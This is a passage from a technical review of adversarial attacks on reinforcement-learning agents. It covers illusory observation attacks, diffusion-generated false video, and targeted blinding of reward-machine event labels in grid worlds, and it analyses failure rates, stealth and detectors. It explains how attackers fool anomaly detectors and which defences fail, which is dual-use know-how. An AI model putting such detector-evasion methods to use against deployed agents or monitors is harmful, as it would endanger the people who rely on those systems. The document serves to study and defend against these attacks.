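The detector flagged the consistent attacks hardly more often than it flagged normal episodes. In Cartpole these attacks did no less damage than the learned adversary, but in HalfCheetah they did only about two thirds as much. The trade-off was similar in Hopper at a smaller budget of 0.05. The learned adversary cut the score to 144 and triggered the detector in 96.8% of episodes, while the attack with the penalty left a score of 408 and triggered it in 2.9%.

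The penalised attack had low detection rates partly because its penalty and the detector both measure the distance between an observation and its predicted value. The detector's network also had only two hidden layers of ten units each. In the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a stronger anomaly detector by Haider and colleagues, again with a false-alarm rate of 3%. It caught nearly all of the older attacks and very few of the ε-illusory ones. However, Franzmeyer's team had set ε for each task according to the detector's sensitivity, which a real attacker might not know.

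In this version, the ε-illusory attacks also caused the most damage on average after adjusting for detection. The adjustment counts an attack as harmless in every episode that the detector flags, which assumes the best case for detection. Under the learned adversary, a Cartpole score of 9.3 means that the pole fell after about nine steps, or less than a fifth of a second of simulated time. An alarm would prevent the fall only if the agent had a safe response and could carry it out that quickly.

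### What people noticed

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested whether ten graduate students could spot the attacks. The students first watched one video of Cartpole and one of Pendulum, both without an attack. They then watched a random mixture of normal and attacked episodes and judged whether each showed the same system as the introductory videos. The researchers chose this wording to avoid suggesting that anyone had tampered with the videos. They left out Hopper and HalfCheetah, which would have required more training.

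The students recognised the older attacks with high accuracy. They called the ε-illusory episodes suspicious about as often as the normal ones, and the difference was not significant at the 95% level. With ten participants, the study could have missed a modest difference, and people who knew the system well might notice more than students new to it. The evidence that the older attacks are easier to detect is much stronger than the evidence that people can't detect the ε-illusory ones.

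### What the attacker needs, and which defences remain

A perfect illusory attack needs no training and doesn't use the agent's policy, but the attacker must control every observation from the start, have a good simulator of the environment, and know each action the agent takes. If the attacker breaks in halfway through an episode, the first false observation must also fit the last true one. The trained version needs the true state at every step and an agent to practise on. All the experiments were in simulation, where the attacker can have an exact copy of the environment's physics. Against a real robot, errors in the attacker's simulator would create inconsistencies in the false observations.

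Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the agent gets no independent reward signal while it operates. A robot that received a true penalty for falling down the stairs would soon discover that something was wrong.

Making the policy more robust did little against large changes. Across the attacks tested, randomised smoothing improved the agent's performance by an average of 61% at a budget of 0.05 but only 15% at 0.2. Adversarial training improved it by 10% and 8% respectively. In Cartpole, smoothing raised the score under the penalised attack from 9 to 24, out of a possible 500. These results are expected if the observations are false but realistic. The robot by the charger acts correctly for the position it sees, so making its policy less sensitive to small changes would not help.

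Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore hope to defend agents with better detectors, policies that use them, and above all *reality feedback*, a channel of observations that the attacker can't alter. For the robot, this might be a tilt sensor with its own protected connection. The sensor could show that a robot supposedly standing at the charger is lying on its side, even without revealing the robot's position.

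### Consistent false video

The four control tasks have at most 17 numbers in each observation. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that illusory attacks do not scale to images, and they propose an alternative that does. Their SHIFT-I attack uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. The model generates each new frame to follow on from the last four frames the agent saw, whether real or false. The attacker also steers the frame to make the agent choose an action that is bad in the real situation. In their example, a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing, but the false video shows it already past the crossing, so the agent drives on.

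The table gives average scores over ten runs for an ordinary image-based agent and two defended ones. Both defences, DP-DQN and DMBP, use their own diffusion models to recover the true image from recent frames.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, SHIFT-I | DP-DQN, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 |
| *Freeway* | 34.1 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 19.2 |
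| *Doom* | 75.4 | −318.0 | −303.0 | −302.0 |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

The defences had worked well against small pixel changes. In *Freeway*, DP-DQN scored 29.0 under a PGD attack with a budget of 15/255. But a defence that reconstructs the current state from recent frames has little reliable information if the attacker has falsified those frames too.

SHIFT-I did nearly as much damage when the attacker steered only a quarter of the frames. The attacker still had to generate false frames in between, because genuine ones would have suddenly interrupted the false sequence.

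The evidence for stealth is weaker than the evidence for damage. Sun and colleagues measure realism with an autoencoder, a network that reproduces normal images well and abnormal ones badly. SHIFT-I's frames had less than a third of the error of frames altered by PGD, but the attack uses the same autoencoder to refine its images, so a low error is expected. To measure consistency over time, they calculate how much successive frames differ, which can show that the video is smooth but not that it follows the rules of the game.

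They also describe a trade-off among an attacker's three aims, which are to change what the image means, fit the history the agent has seen, and stay close to the true image. They know of no attack that does all three well. SHIFT-I's images stray from the true ones, so if the agent sees even one true frame before the damage is done, the jump from the false scene to the real one exposes the attack. Another version, SHIFT-O, stays closer to the true image and only erases the pedestrians, but they then vanish from one frame to the next.

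### Newer detectors and their limits

Much recent work still tests stealth one image at a time. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks whether two detectors notice 1,000 altered states from each attack, but not whether the states make sense as a sequence. *CIVA* (2026) compares against a simplified version of the "Illusory" attack that keeps each frame close to a predicted clean one. Its results don't show how the original attack, which limits whole trajectories, would perform.

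*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) reports more encouraging results for defenders. It tests a detector for world-model agents that checks whether an agent's prediction is plausible under the model that produced it. The detector separated attacked from clean cases perfectly at the two larger attack budgets. At the smallest, it caught 62% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it, but doing so reduced the damage to the prediction from 0.279 to 0.064 on the paper's scale.

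The robot by the charger receives only observations that the model classes as natural, and it still falls down the stairs. The paper's conclusion that an attacker limited to such observations can't corrupt the prediction may hold for small distortions, but it doesn't hold for attacks in general.

A detector based on a learned model gives the attacker a second target. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), an attacker with full access to a world model makes small changes to an image so that the model encodes it as a different state. The agent then plans from the wrong state. A detector that relied on the same encoding could make the same mistake, although the experiment wasn't designed to test a detector.

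Agents without a model of their environment can look for other inconsistencies. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a detector based on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the next reward and the value of the next state. The detector catches an attack with high probability if it runs long enough, even when the attack starts after monitoring begins. This guarantee holds only under an "information advantage condition". As the robot example shows, some such condition is unavoidable, because waiting longer gives the agent no more evidence if the attacker controls everything it receives and can imitate a normal episode exactly.

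## Random corruption of event labels in three grid worlds

Nodari first tested the simplest attack on event labels, which changes them at random, in three small grid worlds. Most of the published evidence on label attacks comes from these grid worlds.

### Three tasks on one map

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the three worlds, which share a map. The agent starts in a hallway (numbered 1) that connects room 0 in the north, room 2 in the south and room 3. It sees only the room it is in. One action in ten has a random result, so the agent can't simply memorise a route. Every true label includes the agent's location.

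Cookie World, described earlier, has a button in room 3, a cookie in room 0 or room 2, and a five-state machine. If the agent presses the button again, the cookie disappears and a new one appears in room 0 or room 2 at random.

In Keys World the agent has to reach a goal in room 3 behind two closed doors. Each of the two keys starts at random in room 0 or room 2, either key opens either door, and the agent can carry only one at a time. Besides the four locations, the events are g, d and k for a goal, a closed door or a key in the same room, \* for carrying a key, and G for reaching the goal. The machine has eight states:

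- u₀: the agent doesn't know where the keys are;
- u₁: there is one key in each room;
- u₂ and u₃: both keys are in room 0, or both are in room 2;
- u₄ and u₅: one key is left, in room 2 or in room 0;
- u₆: no keys are left to collect;
- u₇: the agent has reached the goal.

In Symbol World, rooms 0 and 2 each contain the symbols a, b and c. An instruction in room 3 specifies which symbol to collect and whether to take it from the north room (n), the south room (s) or either (x). For example, the label {3, a, n} means "collect a in the north room". Collecting the right symbol earns +1, collecting any other earns −1, and both end the episode. The events A, B and C record which symbol the agent collected, bringing the total to 13 events. The machine needs 11 states: a starting state, a final state and one for each of the nine possible instructions. Nodari points out that this is inefficient,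 since two stored values would hold the same information.

Nodari first considered a larger public collection of memory tasks, but those tasks require the agent to remember things that are awkward to express as true-or-false events. Nodari concedes that the three worlds used instead are similar to one another and probably too simple to represent real applications.

### Training, and the nine discarded agents

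Nodari trained 20 agents for each world using QRM with neural networks, ten with automatic reward shaping and ten without. Training lasted 300,000 steps in Cookie World, 1,000,000 in Keys World and 200,000 in Symbol World, always with correct labels. A later paper, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), deals with learning from incorrect labels.

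Each finished agent then played 1,000 episodes of at most 500 steps under each condition. Without an attack, every agent that Nodari kept completed its task in every episode. These episodes averaged 35.8 steps in Cookie World, 65.0 in Keys World and 18.6 in Symbol World, with or without shaping.

In Keys World, Nodari kept only the one plain agent out of ten that had learned an optimal policy, so every figure for plain agents there describes that single agent. Most of the ten had learned to walk into a wall at certain points in the hallway. During training, a random movement or a random exploratory action eventually freed them, but without exploration the ten agents succeeded in only about 30% of episodes.

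A thousand episodes measure that agent's failure rate to within about three percentage points, but they don't show how much other agents would differ. The ten shaped agents all learned the task, and their results are better evidence about Keys World.

### How the labels were altered

Both attacks alter each label independently with a fixed probability p. Nodari tested seven values of p between 1% and 50%.

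The thesis specifies that in random blinding, the attacker replaces the label with one of its proper subsets, chosen uniformly at random.

The thesis doesn't spell out its procedure for random hallucination, but Nodari and Cerutti (2023) describe theirs in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. They randomly pick one event from the label and one from the full list, then replace the first with the second, or delete it if the two are the same. Their results for Cookie World and Symbol World match the thesis's figures for plain agents at every corruption level, so the thesis almost certainly used the same method.

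Random hallucination always removes one true event and usually replaces it with another, while random blinding never adds events but can remove every event in the label. Comparing the two attacks therefore doesn't show how adding events differs from removing them.

### Measuring failure and conspicuousness

Nodari's two main measures are the *failure rate*, the share of episodes in which the agent doesn't complete its task, and the *tampering rate*, the share of an episode's labels that the attacker altered. Both are averages over all agents of one type. In Cookie World and Keys World an agent can fail only by running out of time, while in Symbol World it can also fail by collecting the wrong symbol.

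An *impact score* combines the two measures:

impact = α√F / (T + α),

where F is the failure rate, T is the tampering rate and α is a constant. The score rises with the damage and falls as the attack becomes more conspicuous. Nodari set α to 0.5, on the assumption that an attacker who alters 20% of labels has a 50% chance of being caught. The thesis calls this assumption arbitrary, and no experiment included a detector that could have tested it.

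Squaring the score gives F multiplied by (α / (T + α))², where the second factor acts as the attacker's assumed chance of going unnoticed. With α = 0.5, this chance is 51% when the attacker alters a fifth of the labels, as intended, but it is still 11% when the attacker alters all of them, which seems high.

The choice of α also affects which attack looks best. Under random hallucination in Cookie World, the score peaks at 0.389 with 30% corruption and falls to 0.370 at 50%. With α = 1, the score is higher at 50% corruption (0.494) than at 30% (0.478). The failure and tampering rates are therefore more informative when read separately.

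The tampering rate also does not distinguish obvious changes from subtle ones. In Cookie World, the true label in the hallway is {1}. Five of the eight equally likely hallucinations leave the label without a location, so a simple check could reject the altered label. A change from {1} to {2} would pass that check.

### Failure rates at 50% corruption

| World | Plain, hallucination | Plain, blinding | Shaped, hallucination | Shaped, blinding |
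|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 54.8% | 11.7% | 50.5% | 11.9% |
| Keys World | 80.9% (one agent) | 59.1% (one agent) | 79.2% | 63.6% |
| Symbol World | 7.1% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 0.01% |

Hallucination caused more failures than blinding in every world, from about a third more in Keys World to almost five times as many in Cookie World. Success rates differed just as much between worlds. With half of all labels altered, agents in Symbol World still succeeded at least 92% of the time.

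The ranking was the same at lower corruption rates. At 10% corruption, the plain agents' failure rates under hallucination were 15.8% in Cookie World, 18.5% in Keys World and 0.7% in Symbol World. Under blinding, they were 1.5%, 10.3% and 0%.

Successful agents also became slower. At 50% corruption, the plain agent in Keys World needed 113 steps on average under hallucination and 110 under blinding, up from 65. Because the two figures are similar, Nodari concludes that the delay comes from unreliable labels in general and not from false events in particular. But the averages include only successful episodes, so they leave out the agents that got completely stuck.

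### Cookie World: one deletion, one wrong room

Nodari describes the Cookie World agents as fairly robust to blinding but doesn't explain why 11.7% of episodes still failed. The transition that depends on the *absence* of c may explain these failures, since blinding can trigger it by hiding c. If blinding could only delay the machine, an agent should eventually recover when a later label got through. The transition's effect is easy to calculate.

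Suppose the agent has pressed the button and enters the first of the two rooms. Half the time the cookie is there, and the true label is {0, c} or {2, c}. Take the first case. At each step, one of three things happens:

- with probability 1 − p the label arrives intact, and the machine records the cookie's true location;
- with probability p/3 the label becomes {0}, and the machine records that the cookie is in room 2;
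- with probability 2p/3 the label becomes {c} or {}, and the machine state doesn't change.

Assume that the agent stays in the room until the machine state changes, and that it never recovers from a wrong state. The probability of failure is then

½ · (p/3) / (1 − p + p/3) = p / (6 − 4p).

| Labels altered | Calculated failure rate | Measured, plain | Measured, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
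| 20% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| 40% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 11.7% | 11.9% |

The calculation is inferred from the machine's design and is not in the thesis. It uses no measured failure rates, yet comes within one percentage point of every result in the table. This is good evidence that nearly all the failures under blinding came from deletions that created false information, but confirming it would require a record of the machine states in each failed episode.

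The low failure rate also implies that Nodari counted successes by what happened in the grid world, not by what the machine registered. Half of the labels that contained C, for "the agent has eaten the cookie", would have been altered too, and the machine would have missed those events. If success had depended on the machine registering C, at least half of the episodes would have failed.

Hallucination can mislead the same machine in more places. After the button press, the agent has to walk along the hallway, where each true label is {1}. A quarter of the possible hallucinations turn {1} into {0} or {2}. In u₁, either label makes the machine rule out a room that the agent hasn't entered. Because the cookie's location is random, it is wrong to do so half the time. Blinding can only turn {1} into {}, which has no effect.

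A hallucination can also occur before the agent reaches the button. Changing {3, b} to {3, B} moves the machine to u₁ when there is no cookie anywhere. These routes follow from the machine's transitions and are consistent with the large gap between the two attacks in Cookie World, but the thesis has no data on how often each one occurred.

### Keys World: more chances to be misled

For Keys World, Nodari concludes only that the agents are sensitive to any kind of label noise. The structure of the machine may explain why blinding did much more harm here than in Cookie World.

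In Cookie World, a deletion can create a false location only if the cookie is in the first room the agent searches, which happens in half of episodes. In Keys World, the first room contains at least one key in three quarters of episodes. For example, if the attacker deletes k from {0, k}, the machine receives {0} and moves to the state for two keys in room 2.

The same danger arises after the agent picks up its first key. If the second key is still in the same room, the true label is {2, \*, k}. If corruption removes k, the label becomes {2, \*}, which is the label for a room the agent has just emptied. Depending on the machine's current state, this could make it record that no keys are left when one is still there. The task is also nearly twice as long as Cookie World's, which gives random corruption more chances to alter one of these labels.

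The same reasoning helps explain the high failure rate under hallucination. False search results can't affect Cookie World's machine until the agent presses the button, but the Keys World machine starts in u₀, where the search has already begun. If a hallucination changes {1} to {0} at the first step, the machine records that both keys are in room 2, which is false in three out of four episodes.

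### Symbol World: a wrong goal or a short delay

Nodari explains the mechanism in detail only for Symbol World. Every failure under hallucination had a reward of exactly −1, which means the agent had collected a wrong symbol rather than running out of time. The agents also failed about as quickly as they normally succeeded, after an average of 22.6 steps at 50% corruption, compared with 22.3 for successful episodes. Nodari concludes that these agents efficiently followed false instructions.

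This can happen only when the agent first reads the instruction. Once the machine has left its starting state, its goal stays the same until the agent collects a symbol, and later noise can't replace one instruction with another. Nodari and Cerutti add that the agent would still fail even if all noise stopped right after the false instruction. They attribute the low failure rate to the precise timing required, the larger number of events and the task's more predictable structure.

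For the label {3, a, n}, a hallucination replaces one of the three events with one drawn from a list of 13, which gives 39 equally likely combinations. Four of them produce a different valid instruction, because a can become b or c and n can become s or x. The other 35 produce a label that matches no instruction, so the machine stays in u₀ until the next label arrives.

Even a false instruction isn't always harmful. If n becomes x, the agent may still happen to choose the north room, and if the original instruction allowed either room, changing x to n or s does no harm. Averaged over the nine instructions, three combinations in 39 lead to failure, assuming that all instructions are equally common and that an agent told "either room" picks the right one half the time. If the agent stays in room 3 until the machine receives a valid instruction, its probability of failure is

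3p / (39 − 35p).

At 50% corruption this gives 7.0%, close to the measured 7.1% for plain agents and 7.2% for shaped ones. At 30% it gives 3.2%, while the measured rates were 3.4% and 2.7%. Neither publication makes this inference, but it supports Nodari's explanation and gives further reason to think that both used the same procedure.

Blinding can only hide an instruction, so the agent has to wait for an intact label. At 50% corruption, the plain agents took 22.3 steps instead of 18.6 and never failed in 10,000 episodes. The shaped agents failed in one or two episodes out of 10,000 at each level from 10% upwards, each time by collecting the wrong symbol. Nodari did not expect these failures and suggests that a rare sequence of events or the attack itself might have caused them.

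### Whether reward shaping helped

Reward shaping made little difference to failure rates under random corruption, and its clearest benefit was speed. In Cookie World at 50% hallucination, successful shaped agents needed 37.2 steps and plain agents 45.0. Both types were equally fast with correct labels, so the gap must come from how they behaved when the machine state didn't match the observation. In Keys World, the shaped agents failed slightly more often under blinding than the plain agent, though Nodari suspects the plain agent was a lucky case.

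Erdelez's bachelor's thesis, *Reward Machines: Effects of Noisy Labelling Functions in Complex Grid Environments in Reinforcement Learning*, also found mixed effects. Erdelez tested several learning methods in two other grid worlds, replacing 0 to 90% of detected events with random ones. Shaping slightly helped one method at some noise levels. But another method, which divides the task into smaller subtasks, lost about 0.7 in reward at 10% noise when combined with shaping, on a scale where an optimal policy earns 1.

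In that study, the labels were already noisy during training, so the noise distorted the agents' rewards and policies as well as their machine states. The noise also affected only steps on which an event had occurred. The results therefore neither confirm nor contradict Nodari's, but they suggest that the effect of shaping depends on the learning method.

### What a deliberate attacker could do differently

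Nodari interprets the results both as a measure of how agents cope with a faulty event detector and as the minimum that any planned attack should achieve. The second interpretation is a sensible benchmark, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what an attacker could do.

Most random label changes did not make the agent fail. At 1% corruption, a typical Symbol World episode contains about 0.19 altered labels, and hallucination made the plain agents fail in 0.09% of episodes, so only about one altered label in 200 caused a failure. The same calculation for Cookie World gives about one in 20. An attacker who recognised the instruction in Symbol World would need to alter only one label, by replacing the instruction the first time it appeared. Random noise would almost never do this, and Nodari tested no planned hallucination attack.

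Random blinding also can't keep an event hidden for long. At 50% corruption, the chance of altering ten labels in a row is 1 in 1,024, so the agent soon receives the information it was missing. An attacker who deletes the same event every time, as in Nodari's targeted experiments, prevents the agent from ever receiving it. None of the plain Symbol World agents failed under random blinding, but this doesn't show that they could withstand persistent blinding.

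The same limitation affects the first reading. Real detectors often repeat the same mistake, for example when poor light hides an object for as long as the agent stays in the room. Such errors are more like a persistent attack than independent random noise, so even the blinding results may make these agents look more reliable than they would be with a faulty camera.

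## Hiding chosen events and chosen transitions

Random blinding rarely keeps an event hidden for long, so Nodari also designed blinding attacks in which the attacker chooses what to hide and when, and ran them on the same agents.

### Choosing a target

The attacker starts by watching. It reads the labels on their way to the reward machine, passes them on unchanged and lists every different label it sees. Nodari then ranks these labels by three rules, using the second and third only to break ties:

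- *Reliability*: prefer the label that appeared in the most episodes.
- *Early appearance*: prefer the label that appeared at the earliest time step.
- *Rarity*: prefer the label that appeared the fewest times overall.

The reliability rule keeps the attacker from waiting for an event that may never happen, since an attack on an event that occurs in only one episode in ten has nothing to hide in the other nine. The early-appearance rule is based on the assumption that a mismatch between the machine state and the real task does more harm the sooner it starts, and the rarity rule on the assumption that a rare label carries more information than a common one. Nodari concedes that one could argue for or against each rule, and mentions a weighted sum of several criteria as an alternative.

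The order of the rules affects which label the attacker chooses. In Cookie World the agent starts in the hallway, so the label {1} appears at the first step of every episode. No label can be more reliable or appear earlier, so {1} ranks first even though it is very common and carries little information. The label for pressing the button also appears in every episode, but normally only once, so the attacker would have chosen it if rarity had been the second rule.

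Nodari tested two versions of this attack. The *compound* version hides a chosen label entirely. The *atomic* version removes a single chosen event wherever it occurs and leaves the rest of the label intact, which should be less conspicuous.

### Choosing the moment

The same label can occur many times in an episode, so the attacker also needs a timing rule. Nodari tried three:

- *All instances*: hide the target every time it appears.
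- *First stream*: hide the first unbroken run of the target, then stop for good.
- *Triggered stream*: each time the target appears, start hiding it with a fixed probability, continue to the end of that run, then stop for good.

Hiding every instance withholds the most information but also gives the victim the most chances to notice. The first-stream rule covers a whole run because hiding a single label would achieve nothing if the same label arrived again at the next step. Nodari also hoped that by the end of the run the agent would have moved to a place where the event could not recur, but calls this speculation. The triggered rule used trigger probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%. A lower probability tends to delay the attack. If the target keeps appearing, the attack starts on average at the target's second appearance with a 50% trigger and between its third and fourth with a 30% trigger.

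### From labels to transitions

An *event-blinding attack* chooses its target by label or event. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the policy or the reward machine, so the attack is nearly black-box. But it also hides many labels that would have had no effect. For example, the label {2} affects the Cookie World machine in u₁, when the agent is searching for the cookie, but not in u₀. An event-blinding attacker hides {2} in both states.

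An *edge-blinding attack* targets a transition of the reward machine, shown as an edge in a diagram of the machine. The attacker reads the current machine state at every step and hides a label only if it would trigger the chosen transition. This makes the attack grey-box, but it should require far fewer changes. A *state-blinding attack* is an edge-blinding attack on all the transitions that lead into one machine state. The ranking and timing rules are otherwise the same.

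### Failure and tampering rates

The table gives the failure rate for each attack, with the tampering rate in brackets. Each row covers ten agents, except the plain Keys World row, which covers one.

| Agents | Event, all instances | Event, first stream | Event, 30% trigger | Edge, all instances | Edge, first stream | Edge, 30% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World, plain | 80.0% (88.9%) | 70.0% (73.6%) | 56.9% (75.3%) | 100% (73.4%) | 0% (2.68%) | 0% (0.84%) |
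| Cookie World, shaped | 20.5% (58.4%) | 0.5% (15.7%) | 2.0% (22.2%) | 100% (93.0%) | 0% (2.71%) | 0% (0.84%) |
| Keys World, plain (one agent) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 99.1% (87.0%) | 100% (63.9%) | 66.4% (0.19%) | 66.4% (0.13%) |
| Keys World, shaped | 95.2% (86.1%) | 0% (4.95%) | 17.0% (58.9%) | 57.3% (85.9%) | 4.3% (0.82%) | 1.5% (0.52%) |
| Symbol World, plain | 70.1% (98.9%) | 39.5% (53.7%) | 31.6% (83.4%) | 11.6% (73.2%) | 0% (0.62%) | 0% (0.19%) |
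| Symbol World, shaped | 47.4% (98.3%) | 0% (22.9%) | 7.4% (72.1%) | 11.5% (76.9%) | 0% (0.61%) | 0% (0.18%) |

State-blinding gave the same results as edge-blinding except for the plain agents in Keys World and Symbol World. Those agents failed at the same or nearly the same rate under both attacks, but in Keys World the attacker altered more labels with state-blinding.

Deliberate blinding did far more damage than random blinding, which had never made a plain Symbol World agent fail. But most of the high failure rates came with tampering rates above 50%, and Nodari accepts that a victim who tried at all to detect the attack would probably detect it. The exception was edge-blinding, which made the plain Keys World agent fail 66.4% of the time while altering fewer than two labels in a thousand. Nodari calls this result extremely promising but notes that it comes from one agent.

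### Why hiding an empty hallway stopped the agents

Atomic and compound event-blinding gave identical results in every world. Nodari infers that both picked a label containing a single event, and in these worlds only an empty room produces one. The ranking rules suggest that this room was the hallway. The attack therefore changed the label {1} to {} and made most of the plain agents fail.

Desynchronisation can't explain this result, although Nodari expected blinding to work that way. None of the transitions described in the thesis depends on {1}. The machines respond to what the agent finds or does in rooms 0, 2 and 3, but not to an empty hallway, so a machine stays in the same state whether it receives {1} or {}.

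The plain Keys World agent provides the clearest evidence. When the attacker hid every instance, it altered 100% of the labels, so the agent must have stayed in the hallway throughout all 1,000 episodes. The machine was in u₀, the correct state for an agent that has not yet searched for the keys, and the agent's view of the hallway was also correct. If the policy had used only the observation and the machine state, the agent would have set off as usual.

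The label probably reached the policy through the agent's observations. Toro Icarte and colleagues, who designed these worlds, gave their agents a map of the visible squares and some extra inputs, including the current status of the detected events. Nodari copied their network settings but does not list the agents' inputs. If the inputs were the same, hiding {1} gave the network a combination that never occurred in training, a hallway without the hallway event. Event-blinding would then have worked as an observation attack, with the reward machine playing little part.

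The Cookie World averages fit this explanation. Ten plain agents failed on average exactly 80.00% of the time with all instances hidden and 70.00% with the first stream hidden. This suggests that eight agents in the first case and seven in the second failed every time, while the rest never failed. Separately trained networks can differ like this on an unfamiliar input. Random blinding also changes {1} to {}, but seldom for many steps in a row, so the agent soon gets a familiar input again.

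Nodari offers another explanation for Symbol World. There are nine possible instructions, so an attacker who hides one can affect at most a ninth (11.1%) of episodes. This agrees well with the edge-blinding results of 11.6% and 11.5%. But Nodari also applies the argument to every kind of blinding. Event-blinding made the plain agents fail in 70.1% of episodes, so the attack on the hallway label can't have been subject to this limit.

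The assumption that early attacks are the most harmful held only for the plain agents. For the shaped agents in Keys World, hiding the first stream of hallway labels caused no failures. The triggered attacks, which tend to start later, caused failure rates of 6.4% with a 50% trigger, 10.4% with a 40% trigger and 17.0% with a 30% trigger. The attacks ranked in the same order for the shaped agents in the other two worlds. For the plain agents, early attacks caused more failures than triggered ones in all three worlds, but the difference was clear in Cookie World, smaller in Symbol World and marginal in Keys World.

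### Recovering from one hidden label

In Cookie World, edge-blinding targeted the transition from u₀ to u₁, which the machine makes when the agent presses the button. When the attacker hid every press, all the agents failed because the machine never left u₀. No agent failed when the attacker hid only the first stream, which Nodari explains by noting that the agent could press the button again, as in the Simple Cookie World example.

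In Cookie World, edge-blinding did better than event-blinding because it had a better target, but an attacker could have found that target without access to the machine. A version of event-blinding that ranked rarity above early appearance would have picked the same label and should have done similar damage.

The stream attacks hid few labels. A successful Cookie World episode lasts about 36 or 37 steps, so a tampering rate of 2.7% means one hidden label per episode, and the 0.84% rate for the 30% trigger means one hidden label in 30% of episodes. Yet the runs of the target label should have been much longer than one label. When the attacker hid every press, the button-press label made up 93% of all the labels that the shaped agents produced, which is possible only if they often pressed the button many times in a row.

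Symbol World has the same discrepancy. The labelling function repeats the instruction at every step while the agent is in room 3, and an agent that hasn't received a usable instruction tends to stay there. The first-stream rule, as Nodari describes it, should therefore have hidden a long run of labels, but the tampering rate of 0.62% corresponds to about one hidden label in each episode that contained the target instruction. The stream rules, when combined with edge-blinding, seem to have hidden a single label and then stopped.

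The zeros in the table are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. They show that an agent can recover from losing one label if the label appears again at the next step or the next button press. Hiding the whole run might have produced results closer to those for hiding every instance.

Repeating an action can also be risky. Nodari and Cerutti imagine a drone that uses a synthesised voice to impersonate a known visitor at an intercom and then searches two rooms for a wanted person. If an attacker hid the event that marks the impersonation, the drone would presumably speak into the intercom again. Repeating the impersonation would correct the drone's machine state but might alert the people inside.

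### Why 66.4% appears eight times

The plain Keys World agent failed in exactly 66.4% of episodes under all eight stream attacks on transitions, which were edge-blinding and state-blinding, each with the first-stream rule and with three trigger probabilities. Two independent sets of 1,000 episodes would have the same number of failures only about one time in fifty. The tests probably reused the same 1,000 random layouts, with the same ones failing each time, so the eight results should count as one.

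The positions of the keys may explain why the figure is close to two thirds. In the original version of this world, Toro Icarte and colleagues place both keys in one room, both in the other, or one in each. If these three arrangements are equally likely, any two of them cover 66.7% of episodes. For example, if an agent always collects the key in room 0 first when there is one in each room, its last key is in room 2 in two of the three arrangements. An attack on the transition for collecting that key would then affect two thirds of episodes. Nodari doesn't identify the target, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Nodari also describes each key as placed at random in one of the two rooms. If the two placements were independent, the probabilities of the three arrangements would be 25%, 25% and 50%, and no combination of them is near 66.4%.

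Vulnerable layouts also would not explain why the trigger probability made no difference. As Nodari describes the Keys World machine, its states only lead forward through the task, so it can make each transition at most once per episode. With a 30% trigger, the attacker should have hidden the target in at most about 30% of episodes, and the agent should have completed the rest. The same rule worked as expected in Cookie World.

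A further problem is that the result for edge-blinding with a 30% trigger seems to mean about one hidden label per failure. One label is 0.2% of a 500-step episode. If every failed episode had one hidden label and every successful episode had none, the average share per episode would be 0.664 × 0.2% = 0.13%, which is the reported rate.

But the published rates don't appear to be averages per episode. In Symbol World, edge-blinding with all instances hidden has a tampering rate of 73%, although only about one episode in nine contained the target instruction. Even if the attacker had altered every label in those episodes, the average per episode would have been about 11%. The 73% figure makes sense if Nodari divided the total number of altered labels by the total number of labels in the test. Failed episodes last 500 steps and successful ones about 19, so the failures account for 78% of the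 labels.

Calculated this way, the average Keys World episode under attack has

0.664 × 500 + 0.336 × 65 ≈ 354 labels,

assuming that successful episodes took about 65 steps, as they did without an attack. One hidden label per failure then gives 0.664 / 354 = 0.19%, which matches the first-stream result. The 0.13% for the 30% trigger corresponds to only about 460 hidden labels in 1,000 episodes, but there were 664 failures. Even allowing for rounding, at least 180 episodes must have failed without a single hidden label.

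This agent had completed all 1,000 episodes without an attack, so its ordinary performance can't explain those failures. The test program or the recorded figures may contain an error, but checking this would require the original code or a new experiment. The first-stream result is more plausible because the attack hid enough labels to explain the failures. But it conflicts with the result for hiding every instance, where the agent failed in all 1,000 episodes. A first-stream rate of 0.19% is too low for the target to have appeared in every episode, so the two results can't both be right unless the tests had different targets.

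### What the shaped agents add

The ten shaped agents in Keys World are better evidence, and they were much harder to defeat. Edge-blinding with the first-stream rule made them fail in 4.3% of episodes. With trigger probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%, they failed in 1.5%, 2.0% and 2.3% of episodes. These rates rise with the trigger probability, as expected, unlike the plain agent's.

By the same calculation, the first-stream attack hid about as many labels per episode from the shaped agents (0.69) as from the plain agent (0.67), but only about one in 16 of the labels hidden from the shaped agents led to a failure. Random blinding at a rate of 1% altered a similar number of labels and made the shaped agents fail in 1.2% of episodes, so choosing which labels to hide made the attack three to four times as effective against them. The plain agent failed in 66.4% of episodes under the targeted attack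 and in 0.8% under random blinding.

The plain agent may have had a weakness that its normal performance did not reveal. Most of the plain agents that Nodari discarded in Keys World got stuck against a wall. The one Nodari kept avoided this when its machine state was correct, but it may have done something similar when a hidden label left it in an unfamiliar combination of observation and machine state. Better training would reduce such failures even with the wrong machine state.

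Shaping can't replace information that the agent never receives. When the attacker hid every button press in Cookie World, the shaped agents failed in every episode, just like the plain ones. Nodari still considers the shaped agents more robust because the attacker had to alter 93% of their labels, compared with 73% for the plain agents. But that percentage was higher only because the shaped agents produced the target label more often. The extra alterations might make the attack easier to detect, but no agent in these experiments had a detector.

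### Computing the strongest label attack

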